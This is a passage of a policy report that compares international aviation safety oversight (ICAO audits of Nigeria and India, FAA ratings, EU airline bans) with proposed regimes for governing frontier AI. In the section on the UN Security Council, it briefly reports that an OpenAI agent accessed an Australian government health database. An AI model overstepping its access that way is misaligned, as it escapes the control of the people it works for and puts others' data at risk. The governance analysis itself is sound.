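This is good evidence that Nigeria corrected many of the problems found in 2023. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the system, because a validation mission rechecks the questions a state failed and generally not those it passed. A state also reports its own progress before ICAO decides to visit, so the mission tends to take place when the government is ready. For both reasons, a score is very likely to rise.

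A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If all 790 questions on the 2020 checklist applied to Nigeria, it passed about 554 of them in 2023 and failed 236. A score of 91.3% means it has since corrected about 167 of those failures. Suppose 10% of the answers that were satisfactory in 2023 no longer are, because inspectors have left or manuals are out of date. A full audit would then find about 55 new failures, and the score would be 84% rather than 91%, still a big improvement on the 70% in 2023.

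Some corrections last longer than others. A new law stays in force until parliament changes it, whereas training and inspections have to be repeated every year. *Safety Concerns Grow As NCAA Halts Critical Training For Aviation Workers* (Babalola, October 2026) reported allegations that the Nigerian regulator had not carried out approved staff training, and questions about whether some inspectors' professional licences were current. Earlier that year, an ICAO director had praised the same regulator for putting training first. A decline in oversight after an audit would be expected to begin with training, though the allegations do not prove that oversight has got worse.

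In a letter quoted by allAfrica's *Nigeria Scores 91.30 Percent in Icao Safety Audit As Keyamo Commends Nama* (2026), the aviation minister, Festus Keyamo, wrote that ICAO's team had also raised a significant safety concern after the visit, which Nigeria had since resolved. So a country with one of the higher scores in the world had, for a time, a problem that ICAO considered an immediate danger, though it corrected the problem quickly.

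Nigeria's aviation minister, Keyamo, now wants an ICAO safety rating of 99%, and has called for continuous monitoring and work on the remaining requirements (Omobola, 2026, *Keyamo pushes for 99% ICAO safety rating, tasks NAMA, NCAA*). A public target may keep money and attention on the regulator. It could also encourage officials to concentrate on the last few failed audit questions, when maintaining the hundreds of things Nigeria already does properly would probably improve safety more.

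Only another full audit can show whether the improvement has lasted. Nigeria's previous two scores were seven years apart. If ICAO waits another seven years after the 2023 audit, it will not audit the whole system again until 2030.

### Too few auditors

Long gaps between audits are normal, and they have grown as the audits have become broader. The table shows how many audits ICAO carried out in three periods and how long it would take to audit every member at each period's pace.

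| Period | Scope | Audits | Years to cover all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1999 to August 2001 | Three annexes | 180 | Less than 3 |
| April 2005 to April 2008 | All safety-related annexes | 90 | About 6 |
| 2022 to 2024 | Whole system (36) or selected questions (6) | 42 | About 14 |

ICAO was still recovering from the pandemic at the start of the last period, but its 15 audits in 2025 suggest that the pace has not picked up much. It also carried out 15 validation missions from 2022 to 2024, and some states received other checks. Still, auditors might visit a country only once in 14 years, so the term "continuous monitoring" overstates what the system does. Between visits, ICAO depends largely on information from governments, which have an obvious reason to report progress more promptly than decline.

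The main constraint on audits is staffing. ICAO says demand for its audits and other checks exceeds what its own staff can support, so it needs experts from governments. Of its 114 auditors, 34 were 60 or older at the end of 2024 and only two were under 40. New auditors learn by joining planned audits, so a government that postpones a visit also delays their training. Only 14 auditors can cover accident investigation, the subject in which states score lowest.

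Governments also lend ICAO staff for longer periods. Lenders include the United States, China, France, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the European Union's aviation safety agency. Borrowing staff makes the programme affordable and gives it people with recent experience of regulation. But ICAO competes with the regulators it audits for scarce experts, and a poor country can hardly spare its best inspector. Richer regulators that can spare one get back someone who knows what auditors look for, which presumably helps when they are audited themselves.

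## What loss of market access and outside help achieved

ICAO cannot fine a government or ground an airline, but every government decides which foreign airlines may land on its territory. Some governments use this power against airlines whose home regulators they consider inadequate. The two best-known penalties of this kind are an American rating of countries and a European list of banned airlines. Ratajczyk reports that legal writers see both as responses to ICAO's failure to get its standards implemented.

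The pressure on governments is indirect. Airlines gain little from stricter inspections, and they often hire away the inspectors a regulator has trained. But if an airline can't open a new route to New York because its regulator is weak, it has a reason to lobby its government for more inspectors. According to Aquilina, the tourism industry also suffers immediately.

### How the United States rates other countries

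The FAA started examining foreign regulators in 1992. According to its web page, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the agency assesses the country rather than individual airlines, using ICAO's eight critical elements. But its assessors cover fewer subjects than ICAO's auditors. EconoTimes' *FAA’s Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1* (2026) names aircraft operations, airworthiness and personnel licensing as the subjects of a recent review. That leaves out airports, air traffic control and accident investigation, where ICAO scores are lowest.

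According to a notice with the same title, the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024), the agency rates countries whose airlines fly or want to fly to the United States with their own aircraft and crews, or want a US airline to sell seats on their flights under its own flight number (a codeshare). Category 1 means that the country's regulator meets ICAO standards, and Category 2 means that it does not.

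Category 2 freezes a country's access to the US market at its current level. When Costa Rica lost Category 1 in 2019, its airlines could keep their existing US flights but not start new ones, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. An airline from a Category 2 country that does not yet fly to the United States cannot start. US airlines cannot add their codes to a Category 2 country's flights, and the FAA watches the remaining flights more closely.

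Governments get a warning before a downgrade. The assessors explain their findings before they leave, deliver them in writing, and hold final talks at least 15 days later. The country drops to Category 2 only if its regulator has still not corrected its shortcomings. Mexico is now going through this process. Unomásuno's *FAA terminó la evaluación aérea de México, podría perder categoría 1* (2026) reports that the FAA finished its assessment on 14 August 2026. The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026) reports that the FAA found 21 gaps, which Mexico must close by December. The final decision should come in February 2027, according to El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026).

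In 2022 the FAA tried to apply the pressure sooner. A policy published in the Federal Register (2022) would have frozen a country's flights at current levels as soon as the FAA notified that country's regulator of a safety concern and a coming reassessment. The FAA suspended the policy in 2024 after receiving questions about it. An early freeze would give a government less reason to drag out the talks, but it would also punish countries that later turn out to comply.

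To regain Category 1, a country asks for a reassessment and shows what it has corrected. The FAA can help it write a corrective action plan if the two governments sign an agreement.

### How the European Union bans airlines

The EU created its list of banned airlines in 2005. The European Commission decides which airlines are on it, with advice from a committee. Pierobon describes the committee's members as aviation safety experts from the Commission, every member state, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and the EU's aviation safety agency. The Commission and the committee rely mainly on ICAO's audit reports and on inspections of foreign aircraft at European airports.

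The EU can ban one airline or every airline that a country's regulator has certified, and a full ban stops existing flights as well as new ones. The former Italian regulator Silvano Manera told Pierobon that some airlines on the ban list meet demanding industry standards, but their home regulators cannot supervise them adequately, usually for lack of staff.

An airline or its regulator can ask to leave the list by sending evidence of improvement. European experts may then visit, and the airline and the regulator can make their case to the committee. The Commission can take a single airline off the list while the country's other airlines stay banned.

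Indonesia shows how long this can take. The EU banned all its airlines in July 2007 after several crashes. It lifted the ban on the national airline, Garuda, and three others in 2009, on more in later years, and on the last in June 2018. The United States also kept Indonesia in Category 2 from 2007 to 2016. Yet Indonesia's ICAO score was only a little above 50% in 2016, and then rose to about 80% within a year or so. Nine years of penalties had evidently not been enough to produce a good regulator, and something else must explain the rapid rise that followed. Lifting Garuda's ban early was fair to a better-run airline, but it probably also deprived the regulator's reformers of their most influential ally.

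### India's downgrade and recovery

The FAA warned India long before downgrading it. AviTrader's *FAA restores India’s Category 1 aviation safety rating* (2015) reports that in 2009 the FAA threatened to move the country to Category 2, mainly because its regulator was badly understaffed. The Indian cabinet promised more than 500 extra staff, and India passed the next assessment. The regulator then had four heads in succession and lost focus on the problem.

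FAA assessors returned to India in September 2013. Pierobon counted 33 problem areas, while the minister's written answer in the Lok Sabha's *Safety Audit of DGCA by FAA* (2014) gives 31 findings, on procedures, training and a shortage of staff. (The Lok Sabha is the lower house of India's parliament, and the DGCA is the country's aviation regulator.) India had resolved 24 of the 31 by the assessors' next visit, in December, before the FAA imposed any penalty.

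The FAA downgraded India's aviation safety rating on 31 January 2014. Business Standard reported that Air India and Jet Airways could not add US flights or sign new codeshares with US airlines, and that their aircraft went through extra checks. India soon finished work on every finding except the shortage of flight operations inspectors, who check how airlines fly their aircraft.

By mid-February the government had approved 75 new inspector posts and advertised 58 of them as temporary contracts, according to the Lok Sabha's *Internal Audit* (2014). It also gave the regulator a one-time exemption to hire inspectors from the market without going through the civil service commission. In March Pierobon said that India had hired 75 new inspectors, but by August, six months after the downgrade, only 20 had started work, 14 as regular inspectors and six on one-year contracts.

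The FAA's reassessment in December 2014 produced 12 new findings. They included unfinished hiring, inspectors who lacked training on some aircraft types, and weak supervision of foreign maintenance companies, according to the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Monthly Summary for the Month of March, 2015* (2015). India reported its corrections in talks at the end of March, and the FAA restored Category 1 on 8 April 2015. AIN's *FAA Restores India’s Safety Ranking* (2015) named hiring inspectors as the main hurdle in those 14 months.

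The threat of a downgrade seems to have been enough to get procedures fixed, but staffing took more than a year under an actual downgrade. Whether the downgrade caused the hiring is less clear. The government approved the posts within two weeks of it, so it had probably started the process earlier. The loss of new routes may have done more to keep officials working on the hiring than to start it.

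#### What India's ICAO scores did afterwards

India's ICAO score fell after the United States restored its rating. Rediff (2022) reports that it dropped from about 65% to 57.44% in the November 2017 audit, and Business Standard reports a later figure from the regulator of 55.15%. The FAA and ICAO could both have been right, because India had corrected what the FAA asked about, whereas ICAO also audits airports, air traffic control and accident investigation. India's oversight may also have worsened again between the two assessments.

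Firstpost's *India jumps to 48th rank in international aviation safety ranking* (2022) reports that India's score rose to 69.95% in 2018 and to a provisional 85.49% in November 2022. The regulator later gave the 2022 score as 85.65%. Both gains came from validation missions, which mostly recheck earlier failures. The 2022 mission reused older results for accident investigation and air navigation.

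The FAA was also reassessing India from October 2021 until it confirmed Category 1 in April 2023, so India again risked a downgrade during part of the period in which it made its second gain, of nearly 16 points. ICAO's follow-up visits and American pressure may each have contributed, but the timing does not show how much.

Staffing has remained a problem. In August 2025 an Indian parliamentary committee found that the regulator could not recruit qualified people independently, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*. ThePrint reports that only 553 of the regulator's 1,063 posts were filled. The committee wanted to take the regulator's hiring away from the civil service commission. The government had bypassed the commission in 2014 to satisfy the FAA, but only as a one-time exception, so the requirement to hire through the commission, which had caused much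 of the delay, was still in place a decade later.

The FAA returned in November 2026 for a five-day review that could affect India's Category 1 rating, according to IANS's *FAA to audit India's aviation safety oversight framework this week* (2026). Before the review, India's regulator, the DGCA, audited IndiGo, Air India, Akasa Air and SpiceJet, and Hindustan Times' *DGCA finds ‘serious findings in top airlines’ during audit* (2026) reports that it found serious problems. The approaching review evidently prompted some real inspections, though a regulator with enough staff would be doing these anyway.

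### Whether the penalties work in general

There seems to be little independent research on how these penalties affect traffic, reform or accidents. Button and colleagues used the American ratings to study why countries comply, which is a different question from whether the ratings make them comply.

The FAA found two thirds of the regulators in its first assessments deficient, while by 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1. The FAA calls this "broad evidence of the program's effectiveness". But since 2013 it has removed countries from the list if they have had no US flights or codeshares for four years and little contact with the FAA. The share in Category 1 can therefore rise when a deficient country gives up on the American market, even if its regulator has not improved.

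This probably does not explain the whole change. If 67 of 100 rated countries were deficient and none improved, the FAA would have to remove 64 of them before 90% of those left met the standards. New arrivals could also raise the percentage, since the FAA normally first assesses a country only when one of its airlines applies for access, and some countries will have prepared. Still, many regulators probably did improve. It is harder to say how much of that was due to the FAA, because ICAO's compulsory audits began in the same period. A better test would compare countries that had similar early ICAO scores but differed in whether their airlines flew to the United States.

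The prospect of market access can also motivate a government that does not yet have any to lose. In 2008, ICAO named Kazakhstan as one of six countries that had not agreed to publish their audit results. In 2026, Kazakhstan went through a five-day FAA assessment. *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System* (Comoglio, 2026) calls this a key step towards US flights by the Kazakh airline Air Astana.

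Improvements often do not last once a country regains its rating. India passed in 2009 and failed in 2013. Mexico lost Category 1 in 2010, regained it, lost it again in 2021, regained it in 2023 and now has 21 gaps to close. A pass-or-fail rating gives a government a strong reason to pass but little reason to improve further, so the FAA has to keep checking.

### Objections to the penalties

Many governments dislike having American officials decide whether they meet an international standard. The United States can defend the practice under the Chicago Convention, which obliges states to accept foreign certificates only if they were issued under requirements that meet ICAO's minimum standards. Someone has to judge whether the requirements do, and ICAO visits countries too rarely to keep its results current.

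A government could also use safety as an excuse to protect its own airlines. Blumenkron warns that states may misuse audit results for economic or political leverage, for example by restricting foreign airlines without good reason. US airlines benefit when a foreign competitor cannot add flights, though they also lose a possible codeshare partner. Publishing the criteria and findings, and letting the country respond before a decision, makes abuse harder but does not rule it out. The penalties also fall unevenly. Few countries would be likely to restrict all American airlines because of the FAA's failures over the 737 MAX.

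Penalties can hurt poor countries badly without improving their safety oversight. India's government could pay for 75 inspectors and recruit them from a large aviation industry. A small state without such an industry or budget may lose the route that brings its tourists, and some of the revenue that could have paid for a regulator. Protecting passengers is a good reason to restrict flights, whatever the cause of the weak oversight, but the restriction may not lead to reform.

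Penalties also do little if a country does not need the market. Thai airlines were not flying to the United States when the FAA downgraded Thailand in December 2015, and the country stayed in Category 2 until April 2025. Earlier in 2015, Japan and South Korea, which mattered far more to Thai airlines, had stopped them from adding flights because of ICAO's findings. Thailand brought in British experts to help recertify its airlines, and got ICAO's public warning lifted in 28 months. The two problems were not identical, but Thailand treated the ICAO warning as much more urgent.

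Russia is a more extreme case. When the EU added 21 Russian airlines to its list in April 2022, it had already closed its airspace to them because of the war, so the listing could not reduce their access.

### ICAO's help for states that cannot comply

ICAO launched its No Country Left Behind initiative in 2014 to help states implement its standards. It uses audit findings to decide what a state needs, such as training, technical advice or help finding money. Aquilina traces the idea to 2001, when the ICAO Assembly recognised that most developing states, mainly in Africa, could not correct their shortcomings without assistance.

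To receive help, a state must consistently carry out its corrective action plans. This stops aid going to governments that ignore their audits, but it may also exclude some of the neediest states. By 2004 eight states, including the Central African Republic, Micronesia and Nauru, had not submitted a plan. Blumenkron reports that the main reason was a lack of resources and expertise.

Blumenkron nevertheless argues that, with so many assistance programmes available, it is hard to claim that a state cannot improve. The budgets make this doubtful. ICAO's safety plan for Africa, adopted around 2007, had an estimated $3.8 million for its first phase, or about $72,000 for each of 53 African countries. That might pay for one specialist for a short time. The World Bank Group's air transport portfolio was then $1.07 billion worldwide, but this included investments in airlines and in airports, which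 can improve safety but do not provide more inspectors.

Measured results are rare. In International Airport Review's *ICAO highlights that compliance is key to African air connectivity* (2019), ICAO regional director Barry Kashambo pointed out that Africa had no fatal accidents in 2016 or 2017. This is a great improvement on the early 2000s, but newer aircraft and the EU's bans could also have contributed. Kashambo added that a lack of trained staff remained one of African regulators' biggest problems.

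In the audit scores, Western and Central Africa has closed most of its gap with Europe on qualified staff but little of its gap on resolving safety problems. The limits of outside help may explain the difference, because outside experts can train inspectors and draft manuals but cannot make a minister suspend an airline. The scores fit this explanation but do not prove it, since there is no group of similar countries without assistance to compare with.

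### Shared regulators and borrowed inspectors

Neighbouring countries can save money by sharing specialists. The imaginary country described earlier, with 200,000 passengers a year, spent $1.2 million on a 12-person regulator, or $6 per passenger. Six such countries would spend $7.2 million on separate regulators with 72 employees in total. If they shared a regulator with 24 employees and each kept two officials at home, they would need 36 people, and the cost would fall to $3 per passenger. The shared regulator could also provide enough work for a specialist who would have little to do in any one country.

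Many states have tried some version of this. Blumenkron lists cooperative projects under ICAO in most parts of the world, including one for 14 southern African states, as well as permanent organisations in the Caribbean, Central America and the Pacific. The arrangement makes most sense where neighbours share shortcomings that none can afford to fix alone.

Countries that share a regulator can split its cost, but sharing does not guarantee a good regulator, and all of them face the consequences if it fails. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority in Category 2 as of April 2025. That rating applies to all six of the small countries the authority serves, which include Dominica, Grenada and Saint Lucia.

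Ratajczyk explains that a state that delegates the work to a regional body still has overall responsibility for it under the Chicago Convention. If that body can only advise, the state also needs to be willing to act on the advice.

Borrowed inspectors are the quickest form of help because they arrive already trained. Nigeria's 21-point gain, made partly with help from a regional safety body's experts, is among the largest recent gains that have been quantified. But the skills may leave with the experts. India's six contract inspectors in 2014, for example, had one-year terms, so they could fill a gap for the FAA's next visit but not staff the regulator permanently.

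### Which remedy suits which cause

The evidence that penalties combined with repeated audits work is strongest where a government can afford a regulator but has neglected it or restricted its hiring. India is the clearest case. The audit identified a shortage of inspectors, and the possible loss of routes led the government to bypass its usual procedure to address it. The shortage later returned, which suggests that the checks have to continue, and that assessors should look at whether a government has changed its hiring rules as well as whether it has filled the posts.

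Where the regulator lacks skills, the stronger cases of improvement combine an audit with practical help. Nigeria improved this way without losing market access, and Thailand did so under pressure from neighbours whose markets it needed. Both governments also wanted to improve and had an aviation industry large enough to support a regulator. Very small states lack both the industry and the staff. In theory, a shared regulator is the most sensible arrangement for them, but its results are largely unmeasured.

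None of these combinations has worked well against a capable government that sees a large advantage in breaking the rules, as Russia's did in 2022. Such a government can already comply, so help doesn't change its decision, and a penalty has to harm it more than compliance would.

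## What the proposed AI regimes would require of governments

ICAO audits countries against standards that nearly all of them have accepted, and other governments base penalties on those audits. Frontier AI, by contrast, has no binding worldwide safety standard as of December 2026, and no international body audits how governments oversee its developers. Some jurisdictions have binding laws of their own, such as the European Union's AI Act, but the international arrangements are declarations and voluntary commitments.

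Stronger regimes exist only as proposals. They differ mainly in how much domestic oversight a government would have to build and what it would lose if it didn't.

### What governments and companies have signed

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, did not sign. The companies that signed include three large American ones, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

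The declaration's signatories commit to creating a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by technical standards they have yet to agree on. They will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. They also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. To keep that promise, each country would need an authority that can judge a frontier model, or at least someone else's evaluation of it. The same commitments apply to the United Kingdom, which has a government institute that tests such models, and to Sierra Leone, one of the poorest countries in the world.

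Most of the specific commitments apply to developers. They must disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and must be able to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. All the signatories commit to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, and see value in strengthening existing reporting arrangements. They leave open whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

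The declaration has no deadlines, penalties or procedure for checking whether a government has done any of this. Signing it hardly counts even as adoption in the sense used for aviation, because there is no standard to adopt yet.

The other arrangements of 2026 are narrower or less specific. In September, Finland and Norway led a call for human control of frontier AI, and the Paris signatories say they are building on it, among other efforts. Their declaration also gives a role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links national institutes that test AI models. The network began in 2024, under a different name, with nine countries and the European Union. The signatories think it can make evaluation methods and results easier to compare, and easier for countries in different regions to use. This is technical cooperation between institutes,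 and it falls well short of auditing their governments.

The United States and China have also made a deal on AI incidents, which *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) calls narrow. The two countries matter more than any others for frontier AI, so even a narrow deal is worth having. But an agreement about incidents presumably leaves each government free to supervise its developers as it likes.

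### The American companies' commitments

The United States has relied on promises from companies. In September 2026, six of them signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan for self-regulation, focused on independent audits and internal controls. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters that the companies would be "policing each other".

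The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The White House published the results on X. By 31 December, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post).

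These pledges are more concrete than most of the promises made in Paris, and their deadlines let readers check whether the companies have kept them. But all five are tasks for companies. An airline in the same position would write its own maintenance standards, choose its own inspector and have its own board review the results. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

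### What the United States and China object to

The UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026. France, which called the meeting, argued that AI is a matter for the Council because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australians evidently depend on how well OpenAI is supervised in the United States, just as airline passengers in Madrid depend on inspectors in Lima.

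The United States objects to any international authority over AI. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had told it a year earlier that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI.

China took the opposite position, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. Its government has favoured a UN role for several years. In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI, called for risk-based testing and assessment, and sought a larger say for developing countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. But the 2023 initiative also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development, and unilateral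 measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. China might therefore welcome an international body but reject the trade restrictions that would enforce its rules.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the regime closest to ICAO. Governments would create an International AI Organization to certify countries, and each country would regulate its own companies. This approach, called jurisdictional certification, covers only civilian AI and assumes that governments have first reached enough agreement on minimum standards.

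A country would earn its certificate by showing that its laws contain the international standards and that it can reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues expect the assessment to look at results as well as laws. Their model is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and assesses each country's system against 11 intended outcomes. Assessing results is sensible because many countries in the aviation audits had good laws but weak enforcement.

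The standards themselves could take many forms. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, a government would have to run three kinds of licensing:

| Who needs a licence | Suggested threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone developing or deploying a frontier model | More than 10^24 computing operations in training | Tell the regulator in advance about the training method, data and hardware; have the model's risks evaluated |
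| AI companies | Training above a set amount of computing | Show good security and a record of following the rules |
| Data centres and their operators | More than about 1,000 specialised chips | Account for all chips bought; refuse unlicensed customers; report frontier training |

The regulator would also need the technical means to check that a company trained its model on the hardware it had named. It would control who could use the finished model and how. New liability laws would penalise companies that broke the rules on development and release.

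The first and last thresholds are reasonably consistent, because a data centre just large enough to need a licence could train a model just large enough to need one in about a month. A good chip of 2023 could realistically perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The data centre's thousand chips would together perform 4 × 10^17, and would need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^24. Newer chips would take less time.

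The thresholds also determine how many governments would have substantial duties. Only a few countries have a frontier developer, but many more have a data centre with a thousand chips. A host state, meaning a country with either, would need a regulator that understands the technology. Trager and colleagues intended the thresholds as examples and expected to revise them as algorithms improved. Raising them would exempt many countries from these duties but risk missing dangerous models that need less computing.

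#### Import and export restrictions

As in aviation, other governments would punish countries that lacked a certificate, in this case by restricting trade with them. The International AI Organization itself could not punish anyone.

Participating countries would import AI products only if every country in the supply chain had a certificate. Trager and colleagues suggest also requiring that any AI used to develop a product come from a certified country. A manufacturer that designed a pump with the help of a model trained in an uncertified country could then lose the right to sell the pump in participating markets. Manufacturers would avoid that model, and its developer would have a strong reason to lobby for better regulation at home, much as an airline does when a downgrade blocks its new route to New York.

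A ban on importing goods made with an uncertified country's AI would be hard to enforce because the model is difficult to trace. A pump carries no sign of the software that helped design it, whereas an aircraft displays its country of registration. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that the rules would have to evolve. An import ban limited to AI services would be easier to apply but would put less pressure on the uncertified country.

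Participating countries would refuse to sell advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified ones. Certified countries could still be refused, since governments also restrict chips for other reasons. Existing export-control groups, which cover missile technology and materials for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, have a rule that if one member refuses a sale, the others are not supposed to make it. A similar rule for AI could work fairly well because only a few countries make the most advanced chips. Aviation has no real counterpart to these export restrictions, since governments do not normally block aircraft sales to a country because of its audit results.

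In the strictest version of the plan, a country could keep its certificate only if its own law imposed these trade restrictions on uncertified countries. Normally each government decides whether to punish a violator, and because punishing also hurts the country that does it, each would prefer to leave it to others. Under this rule, a government that failed to impose the restrictions would lose its own access to the market. Governments would therefore enforce the restrictions by default and would have to act together to avoid doing so.

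Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the rule would take more political will to launch, and that if a key market left, others might follow until the agreement fell back to its weaker form or collapsed. They suggest that a small group of countries might start and admit others later. The Paris signatories could conceivably become such a group, but they include neither the United States nor China, and Japan and the Netherlands are the only main chip-making countries among them, so they would not have much market access to withhold.

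#### Why foreign inspectors would stay out of the companies

Leaving inspection to national regulators protects commercial and military secrets. An inspector who can judge whether a frontier model is safe will probably learn something about how to build one, so governments would worry about which country the inspector came from.

Setting the standards would still involve some secrets. Suppose one developer discovers how to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation. The licensing threshold should then fall from 10^24 to 10^23 operations, but asking for the change might reveal the discovery to competitors. Trager and colleagues suggest letting a government recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons, though they admit this would be less persuasive. A government could also assess foreign regulators itself, as the FAA does, and draw on knowledge it will not share.

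Under certification, an international body would assess the American regulator, but no international official would regulate an American company, which might answer part of the American objection. The United States has accepted such assessments from ICAO, most recently in 2024. It is unclear whether it would accept them for an industry it regards as strategic.

### An international inspection agency

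OpenAI's leaders proposed a more intrusive design in May 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The AI agency would cover projects above a certain level of capability or computing. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how companies used their models. Companies could start following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could make them law before any agency existed.

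Inspections by foreign experts would be easier in one respect for a government with few experts of its own, because the inspectors would do the technical work. The government would still have to give them a legal right to enter the company's facilities, protect the information they collected, and make the company comply.

Trager and colleagues doubt that the nuclear model suits AI. Private companies and universities lead AI development, whereas governments led early nuclear development. Under that model, violations would go to the Security Council, which is slow and highly political, and where the United States and China each have a veto. Inspecting the most advanced companies would also probably spread their techniques.

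The nuclear treaty requires inspections only in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and exempts the five recognised nuclear powers. An AI agency that copied this would inspect every country except those with the most dangerous technology. To be useful, it would have to inspect the countries leading in AI first, which the nuclear treaty never achieved.

### A conditional treaty

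*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, which would allow AI development to continue unless it became too dangerous. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

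Governments may find it easier to sign such a treaty than to agree to an immediate halt, because those who think the danger is exaggerated would expect the condition never to apply. This postpones the argument until an audit goes badly. The host state would then have to order one of its most valuable companies to stop, based on a judgement that foreign institutes had helped to make. In aviation oversight, governments are worst at acting on known problems, and few airlines are as important to their home country as a leading AI company is to its own.

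The existing network of measurement institutes is an obvious place to start, but its members compare methods and have no power to stop anybody. Most countries also have no such institute.

### OpenAI's plan for shared standards

OpenAI's plan of September 2026 would require less of governments than its leaders' proposal of 2023. Under the plan, governments could choose whether to adopt shared technical standards. Such standards are more likely than a treaty to go ahead despite American objections, and they would be useful even without an enforcement system. A small country could adopt a competent set of tests instead of inventing its own, and developers would not have to meet different rules in every market.

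Optional standards give a reluctant government no reason to adopt them. It could also adopt them without implementing them. ICAO's members do this fairly often, even though ICAO's standards bind them unless they declare that their own rules or practices differ.

### The designs compared

The table includes ICAO's system and the Paris Declaration for comparison.

| Regime | Who is bound | What a government must build | Who checks | What failure costs |
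|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO standards | Member states, unless they declare a difference | Laws, a regulator, inspectors, penalties | ICAO audits the state; the state inspects companies | A poor score or public warning; other states may restrict airlines |
| Paris Declaration | Nobody legally | An authority to set or recognise standards; channels for whistleblowers | Independent evaluators for models; nobody for governments | No stated penalty |
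| Jurisdictional certification | States that want to trade AI products and inputs with participants | Licensing of models, companies and data centres; power to punish | The International AI Organization certifies the state; the state monitors companies | Loss of export markets and possibly of advanced chips |
| Inspection agency | Large AI projects and their host states | Legal access for inspectors; power to carry out the agency's decisions | International inspectors | Limits on the project; possible referral to the Security Council |
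| Conditional treaty | Treaty members and developers above a computing threshold | Power to require audits and to stop development | A network of AI safety institutes | A pause in development |
| OpenAI's 2026 plan | Only governments that choose to adopt the standards | Depends on how they adopt them | Depends on the adopting government | Nothing for declining |

Jurisdictional certification draws most heavily on ICAO. Both leave oversight of companies to national regulators, check those regulators against common minimum standards, use access to other countries' markets as pressure, and offer help to governments that fall short. Trager and colleagues also drew on the International Maritime Organization, ICAO's equivalent for shipping, where requiring countries to write enforcement into their own law has worked well in some areas. The export restrictions come from arms control.

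The proposals seem to overstate the aviation penalty somewhat. They describe the FAA as able to bar a country's airlines from the United States when the country's oversight falls short, but a downgrade usually leaves existing flights in place. A country that lost its AI certificate could lose existing sales, which would be a much heavier penalty and probably a harder one for governments to impose on an important trading partner.

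The certificate also differs from an ICAO audit because a country either has it or doesn't. ICAO admitted nearly every country and began compulsory audits half a century later. The International AI Organization would test countries before admitting them. This might produce better regulators among its members, but it would give up the easy entry that probably made ICAO universal.

### Countries that cannot build a regulator

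Trager and colleagues expect large industrial countries such as the United States and China to develop highly capable regulators, but consider this infeasible for smaller or less developed countries. They propose that the International AI Organization monitor companies directly when a government asks it to. The country would avoid the cost of setting up a technical agency, retraining its staff whenever the standards changed, and protecting sensitive data from hackers. The organisation could spread its costs over many countries, and could also lend experts to governments that wanted to build their own system.

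They cite Kyrgyzstan as an example of what such help can do. After a 2016 audit, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its aviation staff on site, and France, the United Kingdom and Singapore donated courses. Kyrgyzstan then resolved its significant safety concern. The case shows that foreign expertise can fix a specific problem, but it doesn't show how well the regulator managed after the experts left.

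Trager and colleagues recognize that monitoring is of little use unless it leads to enforcement, and they would require a credible link between the two before counting a country as fully compliant. But their service would supply inspectors and leave the home government to impose penalties, which is the task that outside help has done least to improve in aviation.

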